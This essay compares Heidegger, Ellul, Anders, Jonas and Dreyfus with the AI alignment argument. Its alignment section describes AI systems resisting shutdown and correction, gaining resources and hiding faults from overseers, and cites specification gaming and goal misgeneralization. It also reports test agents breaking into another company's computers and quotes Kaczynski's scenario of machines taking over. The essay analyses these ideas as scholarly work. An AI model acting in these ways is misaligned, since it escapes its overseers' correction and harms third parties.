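# Continental European philosophy of technology and the idea of AI risk

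## The thinkers, the terms and the alignment argument they are compared with

From the 1950s onward, several German and French philosophers argued that modern technology escapes human direction and could end human life. Martin Heidegger, Jacques Ellul, Günther Anders and Hans Jonas made the first versions of this argument. Jean-Pierre Dupuy and Bernard Stiegler carried parts of it into this century, while Gilbert Simondon, and later a group of Dutch philosophers around Peter-Paul Verbeek, thought that such critics misunderstood machines. A second literature, mostly in English and about twenty-five years old, is about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Its central problem is alignment, or how to make an AI system pursue what people intend. Its writers seldom cite the philosophers, though some of their conclusions sound very similar.

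### Teachers, pupils and the war

The German line begins in Freiburg with Edmund Husserl (1859–1938), the founder of phenomenology, which studies how things appear in experience before any scientific theory about them. Heidegger (1889–1976), his assistant and later his successor, applied the method to human existence in *Being and Time* (1927). Anders and Jonas studied with both men. Anders (1902–1992), born Günther Stern, wrote his doctorate under Husserl, according to Fuchs in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*. From 1929 to 1937 he was married to Hannah Arendt, another Heidegger student. Jonas (1903–1993) heard Husserl in Freiburg and then joined Heidegger's circle in Marburg, according to Wiese (2005) in *Jonas, Hans*. Anders and Jonas were friends as young men, and Jonas dated Anders's sister for a time, according to *History after Hiroshima*.

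In 1933 Heidegger joined the Nazi party, and Anders, who was Jewish, fled to Paris. He later went to the United States. Anna Pollmann, who has written a book on Anders, describes several hundred pages of manuscript in which he tried to work out what had made Heidegger's philosophy so attractive and what was wrong with it. He complained that Heidegger only pretended to be concrete. Writing to Jean-Paul Sartre in 1954 about Heidegger's new poems, he remarked that their "when" clauses all referred to moments of nature, never to one such as "when our cities lie in ruins".

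Pollmann ties Anders's radical critique of technology to Auschwitz and Hiroshima. The bomb cannot fully explain the critique, since she also dates two manuscripts opposing the idea of progress to around 1941, but Hiroshima became the subject he kept returning to. His main book appeared in German in 1956, and readers took it for a companion piece to Heidegger's 1954 essay on technology, or to the laments of conservative writers such as Arnold Gehlen. The English translation, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, appeared only recently, and the Political Theology Network's *Günther Anders Today* greets it with the words "at long last".

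Jonas left for Jerusalem, volunteered for the British army in 1939, and came back to Germany in 1945 with its Jewish Brigade. There he learned that the Nazis had deported his mother and murdered her in Auschwitz. Wiese traces Jonas's later passion in defending the value of life to this discovery, and Kutash (2024), in *Hans Jonas*, similarly connects his losses to his turn against Heidegger. Kutash relies on Jonas's memoirs, so part of the evidence is Jonas's own account of himself in old age, but his published work also fits this interpretation. In a 1952 essay, Jonas compared Heidegger with the ancient Gnostics, religious sects that held the material world to be alien and evil. He went on to build a philosophy in which human beings belong to a nature with meaning of its own, and his ethics of responsibility for future generations (1979) came out of that philosophy.

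The French thinkers came to the subject from other backgrounds. Ellul (1912–1994) taught law in Bordeaux and owed far more to Marx and Protestant theology than to Heidegger. The Vichy government dismissed him from his university post in 1940, and he spent the occupation farming and helping the Resistance. His 1954 book is about technique, by which he meant all the methods that people choose for efficiency in every field of life. Simondon (1924–1989), a student of Georges Canguilhem and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, knew engines and vacuum tubes at first hand, and catastrophe plays little part in his work. Stiegler (1952–2020) wrote his doctorate under Jacques Derrida and drew on Simondon, Husserl and Heidegger. Dupuy (born in 1941) trained as an engineer. In his 2002 book on catastrophe, he took the question of how to act on a bad forecast from Jonas, and the difficulty of believing one from Anders,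 Jonas's friend from Freiburg.

### What "continental" means

None of these people chose the label "continental philosophy". *Recent 'Continental Philosophy'* (Holbo, 2006) quotes the philosopher Simon Critchley, who finds no university courses under that name before the 1970s. American departments adopted it first, then Warwick and Essex in Britain. It replaced "phenomenology", apparently because teachers needed a word wide enough for Derrida, Foucault and other French writers who had moved away from phenomenology or were hostile to it. Its opposite is "analytic" philosophy, the tradition of logical and conceptual analysis that dominates English-speaking universities. Times Higher Education's *The great divide* repeats Bernard Williams's joking comparison of this contrast to one between Japanese cars and cars with front-wheel drive. "Continental" names a place and "analytic" names a method,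 and many major analytic philosophers came from the Continent.

The label "Continental" fits philosophy of technology even less well. Jonas taught in New York from 1955, Ellul was a jurist, and Heidegger denied that he was doing philosophy of technology. The preferred term for Heidegger, Anders, Jonas and Ellul in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* is Carl Mitcham's "humanities philosophy of technology", meaning work that approaches technology from human goals and values rather than engineering practice. The entry also includes the criticism that such writers tend to treat technology as a "black box", a monolithic thing whose insides they do not examine, and that most had little first-hand knowledge of engineering. This criticism is fair of Heidegger but not of Simondon, whom Mitcham puts among the engineering philosophers, and it would be odd to make it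 of Dupuy. "Continental" is best taken as the name of a reading list, to which Ellul only loosely belongs.

### The instrumental view of technology

Nearly all of these thinkers reject the instrumental view that technology is a neutral means whose effects depend on its users' purposes. In *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, a lecture to undergraduates in Japan, Feenberg (2003) illustrates this view with the American slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. He thinks most people hold the view without having considered it.

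In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger argues that modern technology is a way of understanding everything, people included, as a stock of resources to be ordered and used. He calls this enframing. He accepts that the usual definition of technology, as a means to an end and a human activity, is correct for a jet aircraft as well as a weather vane. But he objects that a correct description can still miss what matters most about a thing. He also objects that if people see technology as a tool, they will conclude that the remedy for its dangers is to handle it better, and will want mastery more urgently as it threatens to slip from their control. If technology is not merely a means, that demand for mastery may rest on a mistake.

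Rejecting the instrumental view can combine two different claims, one about values and one about control. Feenberg's chart of the field separates them.

| | Develops by its own laws | People can steer it |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral means** | Determinism: technical progress drives history and society adapts | Instrumentalism: a tool for whatever people want |
| **Carries values of its own** | Substantivism: to adopt it is to adopt a way of life | Critical theory: people can choose among different technical ways of life |

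Ellul is a substantivist, and most commentators also put Heidegger in this group. Feenberg explains substantivism by asking whether technology is more like money, which seems to serve any way of life, or more like a religion, which excludes others. His historical example is Japan after 1868, when the Meiji government imported Western machines to strengthen the country while keeping its traditional values. The machines soon appeared to be undermining those values. Feenberg says it is still disputed how far Japan has nevertheless kept its distinctiveness.

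According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of technology now accept the values claim, that technologies carry values. The control claim needs separate evidence, and Verbeek accepts the values claim without accepting the control claim. Loss of control can also be explained without supposing that technology follows its own laws. The best-known explanation of this kind is David Collingridge's dilemma of 1980. While a technology is young, society can still change it but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, investors and users depend on the technology and it is hard to change.

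Critics of technology also differ in where they put the blame, which affects the remedy they favor. In the case of nuclear weapons, a critic who blames the users will want wiser leaders and better treaties. One who blames the device will say that no leader could use it well, and will want it abolished. A third blames the whole technical order, including the laboratories, ministries, budgets and habits of mind that produced the bomb, and expects that order to produce something comparable even after every warhead is dismantled. Ellul blames the order, while Heidegger blames a way of thinking behind it that he believed had been growing since the Greeks. Anders moves between the device and the order. Blaming the order explains more, but it is harder to test and leaves a government with much less it can do.

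### Cybernetics

Heidegger, Jonas, Simondon and Dupuy all wrote about cybernetics, the science of control and communication that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in a 1948 book. It grew partly out of his wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns at a plane's predicted position. Its basic idea is negative feedback, in which a device measures the gap between the present state and a target state, acts to shrink the gap, and measures again, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In 1943 Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow had proposed to count such behaviour as purposeful whether it came from a cat or a homing torpedo. Animals and machines could then be described in the same terms, which were soon applied to societies as well.

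The philosophers disagreed about the significance of cybernetics. Heidegger expected it to replace philosophy as the discipline that orders all the others. Jonas objected in the 1950s that a torpedo serves the purpose of the people who fire it but has none of its own, because nothing is at stake for it, whereas an animal has to keep itself alive. Simondon used the ideas of information and feedback but refused to equate living things with self-regulating machines. Dupuy's history traces cognitive science back to the cybernetics of the 1940s.

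Artificial intelligence has the same ancestry. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the nerve cell as a logical switch. Their paper is a founding text of cybernetics, and their model is the forerunner of today's artificial neural networks. John McCarthy, who coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, later admitted that he had wanted a name that would separate his field from Wiener's cybernetics. Wiener stated the alignment problem as early as 1960, when he warned that people who start a machine they cannot quickly interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

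### The alignment argument

In outline, the argument that advanced AI could be disastrous has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Sufficiently capable AI systems pursue goals.
2. People find it hard to specify the goals they want, and hard to instil them by training.
3. Most goals reward gaining resources and resisting correction.
4. Therefore a capable enough system could cause a loss that nobody can reverse.

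The first premise uses "goal" in a minimal sense, close to the 1943 one. A system has a goal if it steers towards some outcome as circumstances change, whether or not it feels or wants anything, so Jonas's objection to the torpedo does not refute the premise. A stronger objection is that a system might be very competent at separate tasks without having an aim that persists from one to the next. The usual reply is that long tasks require persistent steering, and that developers build systems for long tasks because customers pay for them.

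The second premise covers two kinds of failure. In the first, the designers specify the wrong goal. In 2016 OpenAI reported on a program that it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding points. The boat circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. In the second, the designers specify the right goal, but the program learns the wrong rule. Researchers trained a program to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end, because it had learned a rule that matched the intended one only while the coin was in its usual place.

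The argument depends most on the third premise, which Steve Omohundro argued for in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made widely known in *Superintelligence* (2014). A system that is switched off will not reach its target, whatever that is, and more money or computing power helps with nearly any target, so the premise does not require a survival instinct. Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the idea in 2021, proving that in a broad class of simplified decision problems, the best strategy for most possible reward functions keeps options open, which usually includes avoiding shutdown. But a result about most possible reward functions may not carry over to trained systems, because training does not draw goals at random from all possible ones and real systems are not perfect optimizers. The theorem therefore identifies a tendency without showing how strong it will be in a given system.

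The argument concludes only that the outcome is possible. How likely it is depends on how far the system's abilities exceed those of the people overseeing it, and on whether faults become apparent while they are still easy to repair. Optimists point out that engineers normally improve machines by watching them fail. Pessimists answer that engineers can't rely on this if the third premise holds, because a system that gains by avoiding correction also gains by hiding its faults.

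The alignment argument is narrower than the philosophers' case. In it, the fault lies mainly in the device or in how its makers build it, and the remedy is a better device. Technique, in Ellul's sense, can work through committees and efficiency targets, without any machine that has goals. Alignment researchers also want AI to become what technology already is on the instrumental view, a means that serves its users' purposes. Heidegger would have recognised the wish for mastery in this and asked where it came from.

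### Existential risk

The irreversible loss in the conclusion is usually called existential risk. Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 for any threat that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The definition includes a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow, even if it kills no one, but excludes a war that kills a billion people and leaves the survivors able to rebuild. The first half of the definition covers what Anders and Jonas feared from the bomb. The second half depends on what humanity's potential is, and people disagree about that. Heidegger also thought that people could lose what is most important without dying, but he did not mean that they would achieve less in the future.

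### Three grades of connection

The weakest connection between a philosopher and later work on AI is resemblance, where two authors say similar things but nothing shows contact between them. A Cambridge dissertation, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, compares existential risk research with the work of Heidegger, Arendt and Anders and finds that scholars in the field tend to sidestep the questions those three had raised. The comparison was made afterwards and does not show that the three influenced the field. Resemblance can also come from a shared source. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has banned machines for fear that they will replace humankind, and Alan Turing mentioned the book in 1951 when he predicted that machines would one day take control.

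Citation is stronger evidence, since it shows at least that an author knew the name, but it may show little more. A reference in a preface can be a courtesy, and a writer may have learned a philosopher's idea from a textbook without reading the original.

The strongest grade of evidence for influence is a documented effect on a decision or a text, such as a changed draft, a legal rule that its drafters credit to a book, or an argument that fails without its borrowed premise. The effect can be disagreement, and the hundreds of manuscript pages Anders wrote against Heidegger are better evidence of influence than any admiring footnote.

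## Heidegger on technology and the Heideggerian case against AI

Heidegger gave "The Question Concerning Technology" as a lecture in Munich in 1953 and published it a year later. He grants that technology is a means to human ends, then asks what a means is. Because a means brings something about, the question leads him to Aristotle's doctrine of the four causes. His example is a silver chalice for a religious rite, which depends on the silver, the form of a chalice, the rite and the silversmith. A modern reader would call only the silversmith a cause, since only he produces an effect. In Heidegger's account, the Greeks thought of all four as contributing to one event, in which something hidden comes into view. He calls this event bringing-forth, a kind of revealing, and thinks it occurs when a blossom opens as well as when a craftsman makes something.

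Heidegger moves from making to knowing through the Greek word *techne*, the root of "technology", which meant a craftsman's knowledge. A shipbuilder has to picture the finished ship before he can choose and shape his timber. Heidegger concludes that technology is a way of revealing, meaning a way in which things show up for people as one sort of thing and not another. *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2025) gives the example of a forest, which can show up as sacred or as a supply of wood. The etymology doesn't prove much, since a word's origin can't establish what a turbine is, so the argument has to rest on Heidegger's examples of modern technology.

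### The river and the power plant

According to Heidegger, modern technology differs from older technology in demanding that nature supply energy that people can extract and store. An old windmill turns when the wind blows but stores no energy. Peasants used to sow grain and watch over its growth, but farming has become a food industry. Industry takes ore from the ground, uranium from the ore and atomic energy from the uranium, always aiming for the greatest yield at the least expense.

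Heidegger's best-known example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. For centuries a wooden bridge had joined the banks and left the river as it was. The plant dams the river and makes it part of the works, so the Rhine now appears as a supplier of water pressure. Heidegger expects the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape. He replies that perhaps it is, but only as a sight that the holiday industry keeps on call for tour groups.

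Heidegger calls whatever stands by, ready for further use, standing-reserve (*Bestand*). The term means more than "stock" and differs from "object". An airliner on a runway is standing-reserve because every part of it is ready for take-off, even though it looks like an object. His word for enframing, *Gestell*, is everyday German for a rack or frame.

Heidegger thinks people are treated as standing-reserve too, and he mentions the current talk of human resources and of a clinic's supply of patients. A forester may walk the same paths as his grandfather, but he now works for an industry that needs cellulose for paper. The paper goes to newspapers, which make public opinion available on demand as well. People never become mere standing-reserve, because they also do the ordering. But nobody decided that things should show up this way, so Heidegger thinks nobody can simply decide to end it, and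 a plan for managing technology better would only be more ordering.

Mathematical physics began in the seventeenth century and power machinery in the late eighteenth, so modern technology looks like applied science. Heidegger answers this objection by arguing that physics already treated nature as a set of forces to calculate in advance, so the technological way of understanding came before the machines. This is a plausible claim about physics, but he adds that what is earliest in history may show itself last, which means no chronology could count against him.

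### A danger to understanding

Heidegger gave the lecture a year after the first hydrogen bomb test. He said that the threat to human beings had already reached them in their essence, and that it did not come first from lethal machines. People who treat everything as standing-reserve are on the verge of treating themselves the same way, while believing that they are lords of the earth. Enframing also drives out other ways of revealing and hides the fact that it is only one way among several.

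A natural objection is that people must be alive to understand anything, so survival has to come first. Heidegger does not answer this directly. His best available reply is that people can see a bomb and organise against it, whereas someone who has lost a way of understanding also loses the means of noticing the loss. That would make the danger harder to detect, but it would not show that the loss is worse than extinction.

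Heidegger finds a possible remedy in two lines by the poet Friedrich Hölderlin, who wrote that where danger is, the saving power also grows. He reasons that anyone who recognises enframing as a way of revealing has already stopped taking it for the plain truth about things. They also learn that human beings did not invent the ways in which things show up for them. Enframing is therefore not a fate that compels. He hopes that art, which the Greeks also called *techne*, might nurture a different way of revealing, but he says no one can tell whether it will.

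### The *Spiegel* interview

In September 1966 Rudolf Augstein and Georg Wolff of *Der Spiegel* interviewed Heidegger, who asked them not to publish the interview until after his death. The magazine published it as *Only a God Can Save Us* (Heidegger, 1976) five days after he died. When the interviewers asked what now took the place of philosophy, he answered, "Cybernetics." He had explained the reason in his 1953 lecture, where he said that physics would always require nature to be orderable as a system of information. Cybernetics extended that requirement beyond physics.

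Heidegger told the interviewers that he found technology uncanny because it works, and because its working drives people to more of it. Photographs of the Earth taken from the Moon had frightened him. Caygill asks whether the shock changed Heidegger's thinking and concludes that it seems only to have confirmed what he already believed.

The title of Heidegger's Der Spiegel interview, "Only a God Can Save Us", comes from his answer to a question about whether philosophy could influence events. He said that neither philosophy nor any other purely human effort could directly change the state of the world, and that people could only prepare for the appearance of a god, or for its absence. Giorgio Agamben, in a text published by Autonomies (2025), reads the sentence as a verdict on the weakness of philosophy, poetry and politics rather than a prophecy. The context supports this reading. Heidegger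 also ruled out help from Zen Buddhism, because he thought that a reversal of the technological world had to start where that world began.

### Dreyfus at RAND

Heidegger's ideas reached computer science through Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017), an American philosopher who taught at MIT in the early years of AI research there. His brother Stuart worked with computers at RAND, a research organisation in California. RAND hired Dreyfus through Stuart to assess the AI program of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, according to Brey (2001). Dreyfus reported that Newell and Simon had solved certain kinds of problem without gaining any insight into intelligence. Paul Armer, who thought he had hired an impartial critic, delayed the paper's publication, according to the Wikipedia entry *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*.

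In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) sorted intelligent activity into four kinds. Computers could handle rote association and simple games with complete rules, such as noughts and crosses. Chess and everyday language needed abilities that he found only in people: a vague awareness of the whole situation, a sense of what is essential, and a tolerance of ambiguity. A chess master, for example, notices that one part of the board looks weak and only then counts out moves. Dreyfus wrote that significant progress on such activities would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort, whose only existing prototype was the human brain.

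In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus drew on Heidegger to challenge AI researchers' assumption that knowledge consists of facts and rules that a programmer can write down. A rule applies only in suitable circumstances, so a program needs further rules to recognise those circumstances, and more rules to apply those. People avoid this regress, Dreyfus argued, because they don't start from rules. He took this idea from Heidegger's *Being and Time*, in which a carpenter handles a hammer without thinking about its properties and understands it through nails, boards and the house he is building. Such know-how comes from having a body and growing up among other people. When programs of the 1970s began to answer questions about stories set in restaurants, Dreyfus remarked that they could not work out whether the waitress walked to the table forwards or backwards.

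Dreyfus argued that AI would fail. If he was right, no program would understand its surroundings well enough to outwit the people in charge of it, and the alignment argument, which depends on a very capable system, would not apply. The one danger he named, at the end of the book, was subintelligent human beings who had come to think of themselves as computers.

AI researchers responded to Dreyfus with scorn. In 1968 Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a memo titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. One chapter, "Liars?", deals with whether Simon had hidden his difficulties. The most lasting reply concerns levels of description. Even if nobody can state know-how as rules about hammers and waitresses, nerve cells may still follow rules that a digital computer could follow too.

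Papert also arranged a chess match in 1967 between Dreyfus and Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. He had earlier reported with some relish that a ten-year-old beat an early program, and that no program yet played even amateur chess. After the loss, he protested that he had only described the programs of 1965. His wording supports him, but he had also placed chess among the activities that needed human ways of thinking.

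Terry Winograd's conversion mattered more to the Heideggerian case against AI than any chess result. Around 1970 he had written SHRDLU, a program that obeyed English commands about toy blocks and became a showpiece of AI. *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), which he wrote with Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister, drew on Heidegger to argue that such a program does not understand language, because understanding depends on a shared background that speakers can never fully spell out. The book also went further than any other work in this line in turning Heidegger into practical advice. It argued that designers should anticipate breakdowns, because people notice a tool when it breaks down, and that software could help people keep track of the requests and promises they make through language. Flores's company sold an office program, the Coordinator, that tracked such commitments.

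### What became of the predictions

Thomson (2025) recalls in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining millions of moves a second. The win came thirty years after the date Simon had forecast in 1957. It showed that a machine can win at chess without a master's feel for the board if it calculates fast enough.

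Computers took longer to handle everyday language, but any current chatbot can answer the question of how the waitress walked. In July 2025 experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which are designed so that rote methods fail. A year later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a computer cannot cope outside situations its programmers have described in rules.

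Dreyfus was largely right about the method, however. This competence came from neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain and learn from examples, rather than from hand-written facts and rules. But these networks run on digital hardware, so they required a different program but not an entirely different sort of computer.

Dreyfus's defenders have therefore changed their argument. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, accepts that Dreyfus was partly wrong about the engineering. A language model can pick out the relevant parts of a text without rules for relevance, which Dreyfus had thought a computer could not do. Shakeri maintains that it still handles uncertainty but not ambiguity. It can assign a probability of 60 per cent to one reading and 40 per cent to another, but it cannot recognise that some situations call for commitment rather than probabilities.

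The paper also points to odd failures. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that models pass doctoral-level exams but make mistakes in trivial reasoning. Some image generators have drawn trousers with three legs because they fit small patches together without understanding what trousers are for. Such failures are evidence, but engineers may fix them. The deeper claim, that nothing matters to the machine, is compatible with any level of performance. Dreyfus's own claims were bolder and therefore easier to refute.

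### Thomson on the optimization imperative

Iain Thomson, a Heidegger scholar, applies enframing to AI through what he calls the optimization imperative, the drive to get the most for the least. He traces this drive through two stages of modern philosophy. From Descartes onwards, people saw themselves as subjects who had to master a world of objects. They then applied the same techniques of mastery to themselves. Heidegger found the philosophy of this second stage in Nietzsche, whom he read as reducing everything to forces that strive against one another only to gain more force. People who understand the world this way treat everything, including themselves, as a resource to make more efficient.

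Thomson plays down the fear of superintelligence. He finds no evidence that AI systems devise ends of their own, and asks why an intelligence that cares about nothing would do so. He thinks the greatest danger is that people become so satisfied with optimizing themselves that they lose the capacity to find new meaning in things, and then forget that they ever had it. He recalls that Dreyfus used to tell students that the real danger was people becoming more like computers. If an AI system can write a story to order, with the reader as its hero, that is 70 per cent as good as one by Cormac McCarthy, readers may settle for it. If education is merely a way to get the best-paid job for the least work, students who cheat with chatbots are already behaving rationally.

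This is a better argument about culture than about superintelligence. Thomson concedes that a system might find surprising subgoals while pursuing the ends people have given it. That is nearly all the alignment argument requires, since gaining resources and resisting correction are such subgoals. His evidence about AI also dates from the GPT-4 period, when he could still illustrate its limits with a bad joke about philosophers and tipping. The figure of 70 per cent is a guess. If machines come to write as well as the best novelists, his complaint about lower standards will no longer hold, and he would have to rely on his other point, that people grow by doing difficult things themselves.

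### Alignment as a pseudo-problem

Shakeri, who teaches data science, draws a more radical conclusion about alignment. The argument starts from care (*Sorge*), Heidegger's term for the way a human life is always an issue for the person living it. People care because they will die and cannot do everything. An AI system does not face its own death, so it does not care and has no standpoint from which to ask whether it ought to be optimizing at all. In Shakeri's view, adding uncertainty measures or fairness constraints does not help, because they only add more to the calculation.

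The paper gives three cases. A medical triage system cuts costs by denying treatment to expensive patients. A policing system maximises arrests by sending officers back to neighbourhoods they already over-police. A recommendation system promotes outrage because outrage attracts clicks. Each system does what its designers specified and causes harm. Shakeri infers that people should stop trying to give machines human values, because values are not comparable quantities and encoding them as targets misunderstands them. Shakeri argues that the alignment problem dissolves if people instead treat an AI system as equipment, like a hammer, and calibrate it to serve the particular person responsible for its use.

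It doesn't, because calibrating a powerful optimizer so that it reliably serves someone is the alignment problem. Alignment researchers do not need the machine to care about values, only to act as people intend, and the three cases are textbook examples of its failing to do so. The triage system's lack of feeling does not make the problem any easier for the patients. The comparison with a hammer is also weak for systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, because they can take actions a hammer cannot, such as breaking into another company. The argument is still a useful warning against assuming that a list of targets can capture everything people value. Shakeri's method would not support more than that, because the paper presents its Heideggerian vocabulary as an interpretive mapping, and an analogy cannot show that an engineering problem is unreal.

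### Objections to Heidegger

Critics have long complained that Heidegger treats all technology as one thing, and Don Ihde and Verbeek built their alternative on the study of particular technologies in use. Heidegger would answer that enframing is the way things show up in the present age, not a class of objects that includes turbines and radios. But his argument still depends on his line between old and new technology, which is hard to defend because medieval millers dammed streams and stored water in ponds, and peasants stored grain. Thomson tries to save the theory by allowing that cameras, telescopes and even chatbots can reveal something new to people who use them attentively. If so, the theory no longer predicts much about any given device, and researchers have to study each one individually.

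A second complaint is that Heidegger offers no guidance. He wrote that human activity can never directly counter the danger, and in the interview he declined to say which political system suited the technological age, adding that he was not convinced it was democracy. Thomson denies that this is an excuse for doing nothing. He thinks the urge to act at once comes from the same optimization imperative as the problems, so people who never examine it will keep producing new ones. That may be good advice for an individual or a university, but it gives a government no way to decide whether to build a dam or license an AI system.

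Heidegger's Nazism bears directly on his work on technology. In a 1935 lecture he praised the "inner truth and greatness" of the Nazi movement. The version he printed in 1953 explained this greatness as the encounter between planetary technology and modern man. Caygill returns to this sentence in discussing the interview. Heidegger claimed that the explanation had always been in his manuscript, which scholars have doubted, but in either case he linked the movement to his theory himself. In the interview he also said that National Socialism had been heading towards an adequate relation to technology, but that its leaders were too poor at thinking to reach it.

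Sola separates Heidegger's contribution to metaphysics from his failure in political philosophy, which she attributes to intellectual hubris. Thomson goes further in defending him and argues that Heidegger first recognised enframing in Nazi eugenics, which treated human beings as material for breeding. An essay from 1938 offers some support for this. But in his private *Black Notebooks*, published from 2014, Heidegger credits Jews with a special gift for calculation, and in his theory he holds calculation responsible for the modern world.

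The most damaging evidence comes from an early version of the technology lecture, from 1949, in which Heidegger follows his remark about farming as a food industry by saying that it is in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. He left the comparison out of the printed essay, but it follows from his theory, which considers only how things show up and so finds the same enframing in both. A reader can accept what he says about the Rhine and still need another theory to explain why murder is worse than mechanised farming.

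## Ellul's autonomous technique and its route into writing on extinction

Ellul agreed with Heidegger that technology is not a neutral means, but he traced this to how engineers, managers and officials choose their methods. The abstract of *In and Out of Control*, an article comparing the two men, calls Ellul's theory naturalistic because it describes the conditions under which technical values displace other values in modern societies. Historians and economists can check such a theory against events, which is much harder to do with Heidegger's concept of enframing.

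The book appeared in Paris in 1954 as *La Technique* and attracted little attention. In 1961 Aldous Huxley recommended it to a research centre in Santa Barbara, California, which found a translator. Alfred Knopf, who could not read Ellul's French, published the English edition in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. In a note at the front, he recalls that he began to call the project "Knopf's folly" (Ellul, 1954).

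### Technique and its characteristics

Ellul defines technique for his English readers as all the methods, in any area of life, that people have worked out by reason and that are as efficient as the current state of development allows. He tells them the term does not mean machines. *Coming to Grips with Ellul* (2006) quotes the definition in full. A loom counts as technique, and so do a filing system, an advertising campaign and an athlete's training plan.

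Ellul counts magic as technique too, but its results are harder to compare than those of tools. Anyone can see which of two axes cuts better, so the better axe spreads. Nobody can be sure which of two rain charms works better, and when one fails people blame the magician, so magic does not improve. Modern people compare results in nearly every field, and most of their decisions now resemble the choice between axes.

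Ellul calls the choice between techniques automatic. Once people have measured which method is most efficient, they adopt it, and he thinks this is no more a choice than finding that four is greater than three. Technique also augments itself, because each invention supplies parts for others and thousands of people make small improvements in their ordinary jobs. Ellul thinks this growth is geometric, and irreversible within a given civilization.

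The unity of technique, for Ellul, means that nobody can keep the good uses and drop the bad ones. His example is the police, who can be sure of catching criminals only if they watch everyone, so even an honest force ends up supervising the whole population. He calls technique universal because it spreads to every country and every part of life. He concludes that it has become autonomous, meaning that morality and politics no longer determine which methods people adopt. He compares a human being to a coin that starts a slot machine but takes no part in its operation.

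### How a choice disappears

Ellul uses the English textile industry to show how one technique leads to another. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster, so spinners could not make enough yarn for them. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, until Edmund Cartwright built a power loom.

Suppose a weaver in the 1740s dislikes the new shuttle. He is free to work without it, but his neighbours now make more cloth in a day and can sell it for less. He has to match their price, so he earns less for the same work, and after a few bad years he buys a shuttle or leaves the trade. Either way, every weaver still in business has one. The mill owner who later hesitates over the power loom is in the same position, and so is a town that would prefer not to have a mill when the next town will take it. All of them could give sensible reasons for their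 decisions, but nobody decided that cloth-making should move from cottages to factories, or asked the people affected whether it should.

A Marxist would say that this describes capitalism, where efficient methods spread mainly because of price competition. Ellul replied that the Soviet Union had abolished the market and still adopted the same factory methods. But the Soviet Union was competing with other states, so neither case shows that efficient methods spread without rivalry between those who use them.

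### Computers and the missing feedback

In *The Technological System* (1977), Ellul went further and described technique as a system. The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* explains that the parts of such a system interact mainly with one another and are so closely linked that a change in one affects all the rest. Ellul thought the computer had made this possible, because banks, railways and ministries that had once exchanged information slowly on paper could now respond to one another directly. He was interested in how the computer connected them and did not expect it to think or rebel.

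In a part of *The Technological System* titled "The Absence of Feedback", Ellul thought that the technical system, unlike a thermostat, does not correct its own errors. For example, when cars fill a city, planners build more roads, which bring more cars. The correction would have to come from people, who depend on the system for their living.

In the early 1980s, Ellul hoped that small computers might help people decentralise work and power. In *The Technological Bluff* (1988) he wrote that the chance had passed, because states and large companies had absorbed the computer into their existing ways of working. The bluff of the title is the promise that technique will solve every problem, including those it has caused. His disappointment counts against critics' charge that he was a determinist, because it implies he thought things could have gone differently.

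In *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, Gabriel Azaïs applies this work to current AI. He argues that stories about a machine turning on its makers distract people from a more ordinary danger: people adapting their own thinking and institutions to what computers can process. He reads the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research as another such story. That reading was easier to defend before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Both dangers may be real, and evidence for the one Azaïs describes is not evidence against the other.

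### Kaczynski, Kurzweil and Joy

Ellul's ideas reached English-language writing on extinction through Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician who killed three people with bombs and injured many others over seventeen years. In 1995 he demanded that two newspapers print his 35,000-word manifesto, and they did so on the advice of the FBI, according to *The Unabomber's Ethics*. His family recognised its style of argument and contacted the police.

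There is good evidence that Kaczynski had read Ellul. The Society Pages reports that his brother David said Kaczynski considered *The Technological Society* his "bible", and that Kaczynski told a psychiatrist in jail how delighted he had been to find someone saying what he already thought. In a letter to Kaczynski in *Derrick Jensen Letters*, Jensen mentions that Kaczynski had told Judy Clarke, one of his lawyers, to read Ellul. Mosaic's *The Unabomber Technology Nihilism and a World Without Moral Order* (2023) repeats, second-hand, a claim that Kaczynski and Ellul corresponded. The manifesto also drew on the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman.

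Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who looked forward to people merging with machines, quoted a passage from the manifesto in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In it Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people can. People would let the machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, without ever choosing to hand over power or having it seized from them. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. If people did keep control, it would belong to a small elite that no longer needed anyone else's work. The elite might kill the rest, let them die out or keep them contented, like domestic animals.

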